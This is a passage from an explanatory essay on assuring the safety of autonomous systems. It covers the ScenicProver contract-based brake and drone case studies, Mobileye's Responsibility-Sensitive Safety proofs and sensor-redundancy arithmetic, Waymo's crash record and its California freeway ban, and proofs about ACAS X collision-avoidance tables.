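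A further proof shows that if all these guarantees hold throughout a run, the gap stays above 5 metres. The proof also assumes that the car starts at rest with enough room and that both cars keep within the limits on speed and braking. Pacti, an existing program for combining contracts, automated some of the steps. The last step involves nonlinear arithmetic with rounding, for which no general automatic method exists, so Vin and colleagues proved it by hand in Lean.

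A run that breaks the contract's assumptions counts as satisfying the contract, even if it ends in a crash. This happens, for example, if the car ahead hits a wall and stops instantly, or if another car cuts into the gap. The probability of satisfying a contract is therefore less informative when its assumptions are less realistic.

### Three kinds of evidence

For each contract $C$, the tool needs a number that it can safely treat as a lower bound on the share of runs that satisfy it. Vin and colleagues call any method of producing such a number a verification procedure. It takes a distribution of runs $\mathcal{T}$ and a confidence level $c$, and returns a probability $V(\mathcal{T}, c)$. The procedure is sound if

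$$P\big[\,V(\mathcal{T},c) \le P(\mathcal{T} \text{ satisfies } C)\,\big] \ge c.$$

In other words, the bound is correct with at least the stated confidence.

A Lean proof that every possible trace satisfies the contract gives a lower bound of 1 at any confidence level. If Lean rejects the proof, the procedure returns 0, which is always correct. The proofs apply only to components written in a small part of the modelling language that has arithmetic but no loops, so the learned parts of a real car would need other evidence.

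For simulation, the tool draws independent starting scenes from a program in Scenic, a language for describing distributions of traffic situations. It simulates each scene, counts the runs that satisfy the contract and returns the Clopper-Pearson lower bound on the probability of satisfying it. This method also works for a neural network.

The remaining option is to assume a contract, with a probability and confidence that the user chooses. The theory treats these figures as if a sound procedure had produced them. Vin and colleagues intend this option for a manufacturer's specification, or for a gap in the argument that someone will fill later.

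### Joining components

Suppose two contracts hold with probabilities of at least $p_1$ and $p_2$. The chance that at least one fails is at most the sum of the two failure probabilities, so

$$P(\text{both hold}) \ge 1 - (1-p_1) - (1-p_2) = p_1 + p_2 - 1.$$

This is true however the failures are related, so unlike the reactor argument, it does not have to account for dependence. If the two bounds have confidences $c_1$ and $c_2$ and come from independent evidence, both are correct with probability at least $c_1 c_2$, so the joint claim has confidence $c_1 c_2$.

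The rule subtracts each component's failure rate from 100%, so ten components that each work in 99% of runs give a bound of 90%, and a hundred give no guarantee. The bound is close to the true figure when failures are independent, since ten such components would all work in 90.4% of runs. If all ten always failed together, the true figure would be 99%, nine points above the bound.

Adding a proved component doesn't lower the bound, because combining contracts that hold with probabilities 1 and $p$ gives $1 + p - 1 = p$. A design with fifty proved components and one that works 99% of the time would still have a bound of 99%.

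Testing many components separately takes far more tests than testing the whole system. To show at 99.9% confidence that a whole system works in 99% of runs, a tester needs 688 runs without a failure. If the tester instead tests ten components, each must work in 99.9% of runs to reach the same 99%. That takes 6,905 tests without a failure per component, or about 69,000 in total, and the joint confidence is slightly lower, at 99%. Splitting a system up makes sense only when proofs can cover most of the pieces, or when the pieces are much easier to test than the whole.

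### Dividing the situations

Vin and colleagues also introduce a rule for two contracts that cover the same component in different situations, which they call a weak merge. If a share $w$ of situations satisfies the first contract's assumption, the combined bound is a weighted average,

$$w\,p_1 + (1-w)\,p_2.$$

If every run needs two components to work and each is 99% reliable, the system is 98% reliable. Splitting the situations into two halves doesn't lower the figure in this way. A system that is 99% reliable in each half is 99% reliable overall, because every run falls into only one half.

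In the brake example, the radar and laser contracts both apply when the car ahead is wide enough and the weather suits the laser. These rated conditions make up about 35% of the scenes, for which the proof gives a probability of 1. Simulations of the other 65% gave a bound of 93.34%, so the weighted average is 0.35 × 1 + 0.65 × 0.9334, or about 95.7%.

The formula requires the exact share $w$, which engineers rarely know. The tool avoids needing $w$ by drawing scenes from the full distribution and first checking the weather and the width of the car ahead. If both are within the rated conditions, it records a pass without simulating the scene. It simulates the other scenes, then calculates one Clopper-Pearson bound for the full count. This works only if the starting scene determines which contract applies. If rain could begin halfway through a run, the tool would have to simulate the run to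 determine whether conditions stayed within the rated range.

### The results

In eight hours, the tool completed 3,643 simulations of the brake outside its rated conditions. In 197 of them, the measured distance was wrong by more than 0.1 metres at some point. The tool also counted 1,876 scenes inside the rated conditions as passes without simulating them. The two sets of results together gave a lower bound of 95.59%. Including the actuator's assumed 99% reduced the bound by one percentage point, to 94.59% at 99.8% confidence.

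For comparison, Vin and colleagues spent another eight hours on simulations drawn from all conditions. The distance was wrong in 220 of 3,594 runs, which gave a lower bound of 92.55%, or 91.55% after accounting for the actuator. The divided analysis exceeded that bound within 15 minutes. More testing would hardly have raised the baseline's bound, because it can't go much above the 94% of runs that passed.

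The bound for the whole car can't exceed the 99% assumed for the actuator, even with perfect sensors and unlimited simulation. Raising that limit would require evidence about the brakes.

The drone had to fly along a wall in wind, never coming within a metre of the wall or the floor, and moving closer whenever it was far from either. It had two position estimates, one from satellites and one that combined a camera with motion sensors, and the second became unreliable in strong wind. Vin and colleagues proved the controllers and the filter correct, and assumed that the sensors and the airframe perform as specified in good reception and moderate wind. Those conditions held in 53% of scenes.

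Neither method found a failure, so the bounds depend only on the number of runs. With no failures in $n$ runs, the rule of three, adjusted to 99.9% confidence, gives an upper bound of about $6.9/n$ on the probability of failure. Testing the whole drone 1,752 times in eight hours gave a lower bound of 99.61% on the probability of passing. The divided analysis simulated 1,738 runs in the same time and counted another 1,980 scenes as passes, which raised the bound to 99.81%.

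The drone's possible failure rate was therefore about half as large for the same computing time. In general, if no test fails, covering a share $w$ of the situations by proof multiplies the effective number of tests by $1/(1-w)$. A tenfold gain would require proofs for 90% of situations.

### Was the whole car tested?

Vin and colleagues describe the baseline as testing the system as a monolith, which is accurate for the drone but not for the brake. For the brake, the baseline tested only the measured distance and then subtracted the same assumed point for the actuator. It counted a failure whenever the reading was off by more than 0.1 metres, even if the gap was still far above 5 metres.

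A test of the whole car would count as failures only the runs in which the gap became too short. These are probably much rarer than sensor errors, since an error of 20 centimetres rarely matters when the car ahead is 40 metres away. If 3,594 whole-car runs had produced no such failure, the bound would have been 99.8%, well above both published figures. The brake example shows that dividing the situations improves a bound on sensor accuracy, but it doesn't show that the combined argument is better than testing the whole car.

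The published counts also raise a doubt about the 35% that went untested. If perception never fails there, and fails in 5.4% of runs elsewhere, it should fail in about 3.5% of runs overall, or roughly 127 of the baseline's 3,594. It failed in 220. Both sets of runs came from the same scenario program, and the difference is much too large to be chance. Taken at face value, the counts imply that perception fails in about 7% of runs inside the rated conditions.

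One possible cause is that the simulated radar or laser sometimes violates its assumed contract, but we can't tell from the counts alone. If the 7% failure rate is real, the bound of 95.59% is wrong even for the simulator, where the baseline's pass rate was about 94%. Running a hundred simulations inside the rated conditions would have been an easy check, since about seven should fail.

### Proofs by hand and by machine

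The brake's proofs took a lot of time to write. According to the slides for Vin, Miller and Fremont's *LeanLTL*, some ran to more than 700 lines. Vin and colleagues consider the drone about as complex, but they had the AI coding tool Claude Code write the drone's proofs in a few minutes. They didn't have to trust the AI, because ScenicProver generates each theorem from the contract and Lean checks every step of the proof.

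If proofs take this little effort, engineers can verify many more components, and each verified component removes a term from the sum of failures. But the contract that a component is proved to meet can still specify the wrong behavior.

The brake's median filter may have been verified against the wrong formula. The median of three readings $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ is the smallest of $\max(d_1,d_2)$, $\max(d_1,d_3)$ and $\max(d_2,d_3)$. The contract in the paper's appendix lists $\max(d_1,d_2)$ twice and omits $\max(d_1,d_3)$. With readings of 20, 30 and 20 metres, this formula gives 30 instead of 20. If the appendix is accurate, the Lean proof shows that the filter computes this formula, not the median.

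The guarantee for the rated conditions holds as long as the camera isn't the second input. In other conditions, the filter doesn't correct an overestimate from the second sensor. If that sensor is the radar, the car could overestimate the room it has by 10 metres.

### How much rests on assumptions

The theory requires all the evidence to be independent, which is hard to guarantee when several bounds come from one simulator, especially since the tool can use the same runs to test several contracts. At high confidence, independence makes little difference to the combined result. Two bounds at 99.9% are both correct with probability 99.8001% if the evidence is independent, and at least 99.8% if it isn't, because the probabilities of error at worst add up. It matters more whether each stated confidence is justified. The 99.9% for the brake's simulations was calculated, but someone entered the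 figure for its actuator by hand.

The sensor contracts are even stricter, because the argument assumes they hold at every step of every run within the rated conditions. If the radar and the laser each met their contracts in only 99% of those runs, the guarantee within the rated conditions would fall from 100% to 98%, and the bound for the whole car would fall by about 0.7 percentage points. Vin and colleagues accept that their results depend on "reasonable assumptions". Their tool prints the full argument as a tree and labels each piece of evidence as assumed, proved or tested, so readers can at least see what to question. They suggest that wind-tunnel tests could support the assumption about the drone's airframe. A vehicle in use could also carry monitors that check whether such assumptions hold.

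The shares of 35% and 53% also depend on the Scenic programs, whose writers chose how often it rains or how strongly the wind blows. In a place where only 10% of driving met the rated conditions, the average for the brake's sensors would fall from 95.7% to 94.0%.

Both case studies are deliberately simple, and Vin and colleagues leave a larger industrial one for future work. In a footnote, they say that the testing bounds are sound for the simulated system and that they haven't yet addressed the gap between simulation and reality. Zheng and colleagues argue that a probabilistic guarantee should keep its assumptions about inputs, model fidelity and statistics when engineers combine it with others. The tree for the brake includes the scenario program but not the assumption that the simulator behaves like a real road.

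*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) had already measured this gap in one case. The team, which included two of ScenicProver's authors, used Scenic to generate situations in which a self-driving car turns right while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. They repeated selected situations on a test track with a real car and a dummy. Of the tests that were safe in simulation, 93.3% were also safe on the track. Of those that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were also unsafe on the track, and in one the car hit the dummy.

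About 7% of the tests that were safe in simulation were unsafe on the track, which is more than the 5.4% failure rate that the brake's bound allows. The two figures can't be added, because Fremont and colleagues chose their track tests to represent different kinds of behaviour, not at random. But the figures show that moving from simulator to road can matter more than the three percentage points gained by dividing the situations.

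One way to include that step in the statistics is to repeat a random sample of the simulated runs in reality. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, do this for robot arms. They take the average score over many simulations and add the average difference, real minus simulated, on the paired runs. If 96% of 10,000 simulated runs succeed, and 200 paired runs succeed 192 times in simulation and 180 times in reality, the correction is −6 points and the estimated real success rate is 90%.

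The resulting confidence interval is valid for the real robot if the situations are a random sample of those it will face. Its width still depends heavily on the number of real runs, since only those contain information about the simulator's errors. Badithela and colleagues needed 20 to 25% fewer hardware trials this way, but also describe a case in which the simulator was too inaccurate to reduce the number at all.

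## Driverless cars with proved driving rules and tested sensors

The emergency brake existed only in a simulator, but Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes cameras, chips and software for cars, has applied a similar idea to driverless cars meant for public roads. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed proving that the car's decisions are safe as long as it perceives its surroundings correctly, and testing how often it perceives them wrongly. They call the proved part Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS).

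In this design, engineers prove the driving rules and test the sensors because perception is easier to test than decisions. They can record a drive once and run every new version of the perception software on the recording. But a recording can't show how other drivers would have reacted to a different decision, so testing each change to the decision software would require new drives.

### The safe following distance

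Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) defines five rules of careful driving mathematically. A car must not hit the car in front, cut in recklessly or proceed just because it has the right of way. It must be careful where it can't see far, and it must avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another. The simplest case is one car following another in a single lane.

In the worst case, the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The rear car takes a moment to respond, may still be accelerating during that moment, and then brakes less hard than the front car. To be sure of stopping in time, it needs a gap of at least

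$$d_{\min} = \left[\,v_r\,\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}\,a_{\text{accel}}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\,a_{\text{accel}})^2}{2\,b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2\,b_{\max}}\,\right]_+ .$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the rear car's response time. During that time the rear car accelerates by at most $a_{\text{accel}}$, and afterwards it brakes by at least $b_{\min}$. The front car brakes by at most $b_{\max}$. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. The plus sign means a negative result counts as zero.

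Suppose both cars drive at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and the response time is 1 second. The rear car accelerates at up to 3 metres per second squared during that second and then brakes at 4 or more, while the front car brakes at up to 8. The rear car travels up to 21.5 metres before it brakes, reaching 23 metres per second, and then needs up to 66.1 metres to stop. The front car can stop in 25 metres. The safe gap is 21.5 + 66.1 − 25, or about 62.6 metres.

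The proof shows that if the two cars' speeds are ever equal while both brake, the front car is slower from then on because it brakes harder, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end, and the formula ensures that it is not below zero at the end. Whenever the gap drops to the limit, the rear car must start braking by at least $b_{\min}$ within $\rho$ seconds and continue until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this the proper response. A journey consists of safe stretches and episodes of proper response, and an induction over these episodes shows that the rear car never hits the front one. With several cars nearby, the rear car calculates a limit for each and applies the strictest.

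*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) shows how proved driving rules fit the Simplex architecture. The ordinary driving software is the advanced controller, the proper response is the fallback, and the safe distance is the switching rule.

### Collisions that the theorem allows

No car can be guaranteed never to be in a collision. A car in the middle lane of a motorway, with others on all sides, can do nothing if one of them swerves into it. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic of RSS, notes that ensuring future safety is impossible without assumptions about how other vehicles behave.

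Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore prove a weaker property, that the car never *causes* an accident. They also prove that if every road user followed the rules, there would be no collisions. In one of their examples, a pedestrian steps out against a red light when the car is too close to stop. The car hits the pedestrian but isn't responsible, so the theorem still holds. The collision would still count in injury statistics, so a car with a correct proof can have a crash rate well above zero.

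The assumption about the front car's brakes has a similar effect. If the front car in the example can brake at 9 metres per second squared instead of 8, the safe distance is 65.4 metres, so the proved distance of 62.6 metres is too short and the proof no longer rules out a crash. In the worst case, the rear car accelerates during the response time and hits the stopped front car at about 17 km/h. The rear car would usually stop in time, because it seldom accelerates during the response time. At a steady speed, it would stop about 15 metres short of the front car.

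A larger value of $b_{\max}$ makes the assumption safer but the car less useful. At the extreme, the car must treat every vehicle ahead as if it could stop instantly, which requires a gap of 87.6 metres in the example. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the values, since they determine what one driver may reasonably expect of another.

### Ice, hills and better brakes

*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examines how far real road conditions differ from those the RSS formula assumes. Intel, Mobileye's parent company, employed Weast, funded the study and was already using RSS in its test cars.

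Their main concern is that nobody knows the braking values exactly. Grip depends on the tyres and the road surface, and a car in a curve uses some of that grip to turn. Brakes fade when they overheat and work less well when wet. The front car may have better tyres. Even on the same snowy road, two cars can have different grip if the front car's wheels run in a cleared track and the rear car's run on ice beside it.

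On a 10% descent, gravity reduces both cars' braking by about 1 metre per second squared. In the example, this lowers the rear car's minimum braking from 4 to 3 and the front car's maximum from 8 to 7, which raises the safe distance from 62.6 to about 81 metres.

Koopman and colleagues also found collisions that the formula misses. The 2017 proof assumes that the rear car brakes less hard than the front one, but the theorem doesn't state this condition. Suppose the cars in the example swap brakes, so that the rear car brakes at 8 and the front car at no more than 4. The formula now gives a safe distance of 4.6 metres. At that distance, the rear car's calculated stopping point is behind the front car's, but the cars would collide while braking. The distance needed is 9.6 metres. Koopman and colleagues published a corrected formula that also accounts for the gap during braking.

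Setting every value to its worst case would restore the guarantee, but cars would then have to leave unacceptably long gaps even on dry roads. For two cars at 25 metres per second, Koopman and colleagues calculate a safe distance of about 40 metres when both have good grip, and 695 metres when the rear car is on ice and the front car isn't.

They divide driving conditions into many small domains, such as flat dry road or steep icy road, and prove a safe distance for the worst case in each. They left probability distributions out of the formula because including them would give up much of the benefit of a proof. The remaining uncertainty is whether the car has selected the right domain. They concede that this may look like "shuffling uncertainty around", but argue that it makes the uncertainty easier to manage. For instance, a car can switch to the icy domain before a bridge when the temperature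 is near freezing, even if it hasn't detected any ice.

Using separate domains for different road conditions is a real improvement, but it adds a statistical claim about how often the car selects the wrong domain. A car that selects the dry domain on ice leaves a gap of 40 metres when it needs 695, and the proof for the dry domain doesn't apply. Someone has to measure this error rate in the rare conditions where it matters most. Koopman and colleagues left the mathematics of switching between domains for later work.

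### Testing the sensors separately

The other half of Mobileye's argument concerns perception. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues take the human fatality rate to be one per million hours of driving and aim for a thousandth of that, $10^{-9}$ per hour. (Scientific American reports one fatal crash in about 3.6 million hours for US drivers, which would make a thousandfold improvement harder.) They estimate that testing the whole car to this standard would take about a billion hours, or 30 billion miles. The rule of three gives three billion hours, as it did for aircraft.

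They propose instead to build three perception subsystems that use different technology, and to take a majority vote on whether the current situation is dangerous. A *miss* is a dangerous situation classed as safe, and a *ghost* is a safe situation classed as dangerous. The vote produces a miss only if at least two of the three subsystems miss the same situation.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues don't assume that the subsystems fail independently. They assume a weaker condition, that for any two of them

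$$P(\text{both miss}) \le c \times P(\text{one misses}) \times P(\text{the other misses}),$$

and the same for ghosts. Full independence satisfies this with $c = 1$. If each subsystem has a probability of at most $p$ of each kind of mistake, each of the three possible pairs misses together with probability at most $cp^2$. Adding the pairs, and then adding the ghosts, gives

$$P(\text{the vote is wrong}) \le 6\,c\,p^2 .$$

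With $p = 10^{-5}$ per hour, the bound is $6c \times 10^{-10}$. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that around $10^5$ hours of data are enough to reach $10^{-9}$, and that engineers can test each subsystem separately.

That is slightly too optimistic even when $c$ is 1. By the rule of three, 100,000 hours without a mistake support only $p \le 3 \times 10^{-5}$, which puts the vote's bound above $5 \times 10^{-9}$. About 230,000 hours per subsystem would be enough. This correction is small compared with the claimed 10,000-fold saving, and the size of $c$ matters much more.

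Mobileye's later accounts describe two channels, one with cameras and one with radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses). In *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, Weast (2020) supposes that each channel makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 hours and multiplies the two figures to get once in 100 million hours. He estimates that 100 test cars could demonstrate the figure for one channel in a few months. The multiplication assumes that the two channels' errors are fully independent. Mobileye makes the same assumption in its description of its safety methodology, where it multiplies the two channels' probabilities of missing a critical object.

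(Multiplying hours by hours also makes the result depend on the unit. Weast's product is the chance that both channels fail in the same *hour*. Calculated in minutes, the same failure rates give a joint failure once in six billion hours. If failures are brief and independent, the hourly figure is therefore cautious. If one event makes both channels fail at once, neither figure applies.)

A system with only two channels cannot settle disagreements by majority vote, and if either channel alone can make the car brake, false alarms roughly double. Weast regards false alarms as uncomfortable rather than dangerous, provided the cars behind keep a safe distance. Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) give some support for this on motorways in *MTBF Model for AVs*. They calculate that one second of false braking at 130 km/h causes a severe crash only if the car behind is less than 20 metres away.

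### How independent are the sensors?

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues defend a small $c$ by pointing to physical differences between the sensors. Radar works in bad weather but can be confused by metal objects, while cameras have the opposite strengths. Fog impairs both cameras and lidar, but the researchers argue that a camera would miss objects, while lidar would detect nonexistent ones in the droplets. They add that the affected subsystems would make the car drive slowly in heavy fog, so an unnecessary stop would do little harm. A journalist whose review was carried by MacSurfer did not find the case for independence "very compelling".

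The physics covers only some of the ways subsystems can fail together. Suppose all three subsystems, like the reactor channels in the earlier example, make all their mistakes in the hardest 1% of driving hours and fail independently within those hours. Then $c$ is 100, and the bound at $p = 10^{-5}$ is 60 times the target.

Mobileye could compensate for that with more testing. Since the bound contains $p^2$, a hundredfold increase in $c$ requires only ten times as many hours, or about 2.3 million per subsystem, which is less than a thousandth of three billion. The argument can hold even if the subsystems' failures are quite dependent, as long as someone can show that $c$ is no larger than this increase allows. If the subsystems always failed together, $c$ would be $1/p$, or 100,000.

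But measuring $c$ directly would require the lengthy testing that this method is meant to avoid. To meet the target, each pair may fail together at most once in six billion hours, and confirming this takes about 18 billion hours without a joint failure. Measuring each subsystem separately in fog, rain, low sun and other conditions takes less testing. The subsystems then need to fail independently only within each condition, though a condition that nobody thought to separate could still make them fail together.

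Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) describes two fleets of test cars, one that drove on cameras alone and one that drove on radar and lidar alone. This is good evidence that each channel can drive a car, but it gives no information about $c$ because the two fleets never met the same situation at the same moment. Running both channels on recordings from one car would provide that information.

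The recordings come from human drivers. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that the automated car's driving would change the situations only slightly, and that simple adjustments to the data can allow for this. That may be true of most objects on the road, but other drivers probably cut in front of a car that always leaves a gap of 62.6 metres more often than they cut in front of a human driver who leaves 40.

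### Joining the proof to the tests

The RSS formula also determines which perception errors to count. In the emergency brake tests, any reading wrong by more than 10 centimetres was a failure. Oboril and colleagues, then at Intel and Mobileye, count an error only if the true distance is below the safe distance and the perceived distance is above it. If the safe distance is 62.6 metres, a reading of 65 metres counts when the true distance is 60 metres, but a reading of 105 metres doesn't count when the true distance is 100 metres.

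They then multiply the rate of such errors by the probability of being in a situation where an error would cause a crash. From recordings of traffic on German motorways, they conclude that the perception error rate must be below $10^{-5}$ for a car to average a million hours between collisions. The multiplication again assumes independence, here between perception errors and dangerous traffic, but heavy spray on a crowded motorway could cause both at once.

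Oboril and colleagues exclude planning errors from their calculation if RSS or something similar is in place. Mobileye likewise sets a target of "zero events" for its driving decisions. The proof justifies a zero for accidents that the car causes while the proof's assumptions hold, but the calculation needs a separate term for crashes in which those assumptions fail. If a front car braking harder than assumed, or undetected ice, caused one fatal crash in ten million hours, that rate would be 100 times the whole $10^{-9}$ allowance, however good the sensors were.

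### Primary, Guardian and Fallback

A majority vote works for yes-or-no questions such as whether to brake, but not when three subsystems draw three different lanes. *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility* (Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, 2024) presents a more general design for such cases. A Primary system proposes an answer, a Guardian checks whether it is valid, and a Fallback supplies another if the Guardian rejects it.

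The combination is wrong only if at least two of the three systems fail. If the Primary is wrong, either the Guardian must wrongly accept its answer or the Fallback must also be wrong. If the Primary is right, the Guardian must wrongly reject its answer and the Fallback must be wrong. If failures are independent and each system fails one time in 1,000, the combination fails at most about three times in a million. Mobileye explains in its summary of the talk that the design reduces to the majority vote for a yes-or-no question.

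This design resembles Simplex, but the theorem doesn't require a proof that any of the three systems is correct. It only requires each to have a small failure probability, so the result depends on independence, as the vote does. The design extends Mobileye's method to more decisions but adds no evidence about $c$.

Mobileye has also changed how it states its goal. In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) require a failure rate no higher than that of human drivers. They also require the company to eliminate "unreasonable risk" and disclose where it draws the boundary of that risk. The first requirement is a minimum, far easier to test than a rate of $10^{-9}$. They consider it insufficient alone, partly because human statistics include drunk and careless drivers.

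In March 2026 the German certification body TÜV SÜD formally recommended Mobileye's safety management system for cars that drive without human supervision under specified conditions, according to Mobileye (2026). The recommendation is an outside judgement of how the company manages safety, and it doesn't establish how often the cars fail on the road.

### Waymo's record as a whole

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, publishes a purely statistical claim about the whole car. It analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). Waymo also uses other evidence. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes Waymo's decision to launch a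 new service as an assessment of the risk that remains.

A record of this kind doesn't depend on a value for $c$ or an assumption about anyone's brakes. The count already includes any consequences of a front car stopping unusually hard or two sensors failing together. It also includes crashes regardless of who was at fault.

The record is strong evidence about fairly common crashes. Driving 270 million miles at 30 miles per hour takes nine million hours. At the national rates in Scientific American, human drivers would have about 150 injury crashes in that time, and 82% fewer would be 27. Chance can't plausibly explain such a difference. But human drivers would have only two or three fatal crashes in nine million hours, so the record is much weaker evidence about those.

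On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The department found "an imminent hazard to public safety" after cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). One car also tried to pass a Highway Patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas where it had offered them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It was the second such halt of the year. Waymo says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

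### What an average can hide

The good record and the ban are compatible. If a kind of situation makes up a share $w$ of all miles, and the crash rate over all miles is $p$, the rate in that situation could be anything up to

$$\frac{p}{w}.$$

The 27 injury crashes in 270 million miles from the rough calculation above average one per ten million miles. If one mile in a million leads through or up to a freeway closure, the record contains about 270 such miles. The average would be the same even if all 27 crashes had happened on those miles, at a rate of one every ten miles. Breaking the crashes down by location would rule out that extreme, but 270 miles are too few to support a claim that the rate there is low.

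The crash count also leaves out the behaviour that led to the ban, which was driving into closed lanes. Waymo's cars could have entered every closure they met without changing the 82%, as long as no one was hurt. The essay *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* calls such concentrations of danger "risk hot spots" (its examples include running red lights and driving the wrong way) and predicts that they will hinder public acceptance of driverless cars.

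An RSS proof wouldn't have closed this gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues list cones, temporary signs and police activity among the things the sensors must recognise, so their proof assumes that the car perceives a closure correctly. The theorem concerns collisions, so even a car with perfect perception could keep a safe distance from every other road user while driving down an empty closed lane. The specification would need a separate rule to keep cars out of closed lanes.

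Testers can get much better evidence by sampling closures directly. If no car drove into a closure in about 3,000 approaches, drawn at random from the closures that the cars will meet, the result would support a claim that cars drive in on fewer than one in 1,000 approaches.

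## Aircraft collision avoidance with a neural network

Mobileye's proof covers the decisions of a car whose sensors may misread the road. In research on aircraft collision avoidance, a neural network makes the decisions. The network approximates a table that already holds an answer for about 450 million situations, so researchers can compare the two entry by entry. This advantage is unusual, and no such table exists for recognising pedestrians.

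The table is part of ACAS X, a family of collision avoidance systems that the US Federal Aviation Administration is developing. ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, tells pilots to climb or descend. ACAS Xu, the version for drones, can also order turns. Every second, the horizontal part of ACAS Xu picks one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", which means no action, or a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to the left or right.

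### How engineers compute the table

Engineers model an encounter between two aircraft as a Markov decision process. This is a list of states, with the probability of moving from one to another after each advisory, and a cost for each outcome. A collision costs a great deal and an unnecessary turn costs a little. A computer then works backwards in time to find the expected cost $Q$ of each advisory $a$ in each state $s$:

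$$Q(s,a) = c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\min_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

Here $c$ is the immediate cost, and the sum averages over the possible states $s'$ one second later, assuming the system always chooses the lowest-cost advisory from then on. In flight, the system looks up the current state and issues the advisory with the lowest cost.

Suppose the penalty is 10,000 for a collision and 1 for a turn. If a turn cuts the chance of a collision from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, the expected penalty is 10 without the turn and 2 with it, so the table's entry for that situation is to turn. If the chance without a turn is already one in 20,000, the expected penalty is 0.5 for doing nothing and at least 1 for turning, so the entry is to do nothing. Even a perfectly computed table therefore leaves some risk of collision.

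*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) gives the dimensions of the drone version's tables. Each table uses 41 values for the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), 39 for each of two angles, 12 for each aircraft's speed and 10 for the time until the two are at the same altitude. That makes nearly 90 million states per table, and there are five tables, one for each previous advisory.

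Developers test a system like this by simulating encounters drawn from a statistical model of air traffic and counting near mid-air collisions, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally at about the same altitude. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) cites an evaluation of a neural-network version with 1.5 million simulated encounters. The estimated probability of a near mid-air collision was about one in 10,000.

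The usual score compares the number of near collisions with and without the system. For example, out of a million encounters, 1,000 might end in a near collision without the system and 100 with it. That counts as a tenfold improvement, even if the system itself caused 50 of those 100.

### Regions where an advisory is safe

In two papers published in 2015 and 2017, Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues determined the positions from which a vertical advisory is certain to prevent a collision. They proved the result in KeYmaera, a prover for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) describes the geometry. A safety zone shaped like a hockey puck surrounds the aircraft, and the two aircraft approach each other in a vertical plane, where the puck appears as a rectangle.

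The theorem has the following form, according to *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026):

$$(\mathit{init} \wedge L) \rightarrow \big[\,\big((\mathit{advisory};\,?L\ \cup\ \mathit{skip});\ \mathit{acc};\ \mathit{motion}\big)^{*}\,\big]\ \mathit{nocol}.$$

The formula $L$ describes the states in which the current advisory remains safe indefinitely without a further one. The square brackets contain a program. In each round, the system either issues a new advisory that passes the test $L$ or keeps the old one, the pilot accelerates up or down, and then both aircraft move. The star means any number of rounds. By the theorem, if $L$ holds at the start, no run of this program reaches a collision.

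A simplified case shows what $L$ contains. Suppose the puck extends 500 feet sideways and 100 feet up and down. An intruder is straight ahead at the same height, and the gap is closing at 800 feet per second. The system advises a climb at 25 feet per second, which the pilot reaches by accelerating at 8 feet per second squared. The aircraft takes 5.6 seconds to climb 100 feet, gaining 39 feet while it accelerates and 61 feet at the full climb rate. The intruder comes 4,450 feet closer in that time, so the advisory is safe if the intruder starts more than 4,950 feet away. If the pilot takes five seconds to react, the distance rises to 8,950 feet. The pilot's reaction time is an interface assumption, as the brakes were for the drone and the car.

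The proof uses a version of $L$ that refers to every future moment. Jeannin and colleagues also derived an equivalent version without time, which a program can evaluate for each entry of a table. All this took hundreds of hours of human work, but the 2022 paper's method now derives the time-free version automatically.

Jeannin and colleagues compared their regions with the real ACAS X table and found states in which the table's advisory was not safe by this standard. These conflicts don't necessarily lead to collisions, because $L$ requires that one advisory be enough, whereas the real system can issue a stronger one a few seconds later. The team therefore also verified regions that allow for later advisories. Each remaining conflict is a specific encounter that the developers can examine, whereas a collision rate from simulations doesn't identify such encounters.

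### Forty-five small networks

The drone tables are too large for most aircraft computers. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) estimate in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that the horizontal part needs at least 4 gigabytes of memory, even after engineers coarsened the table about 180-fold. The latest version of one common flight management computer has 512 megabytes.

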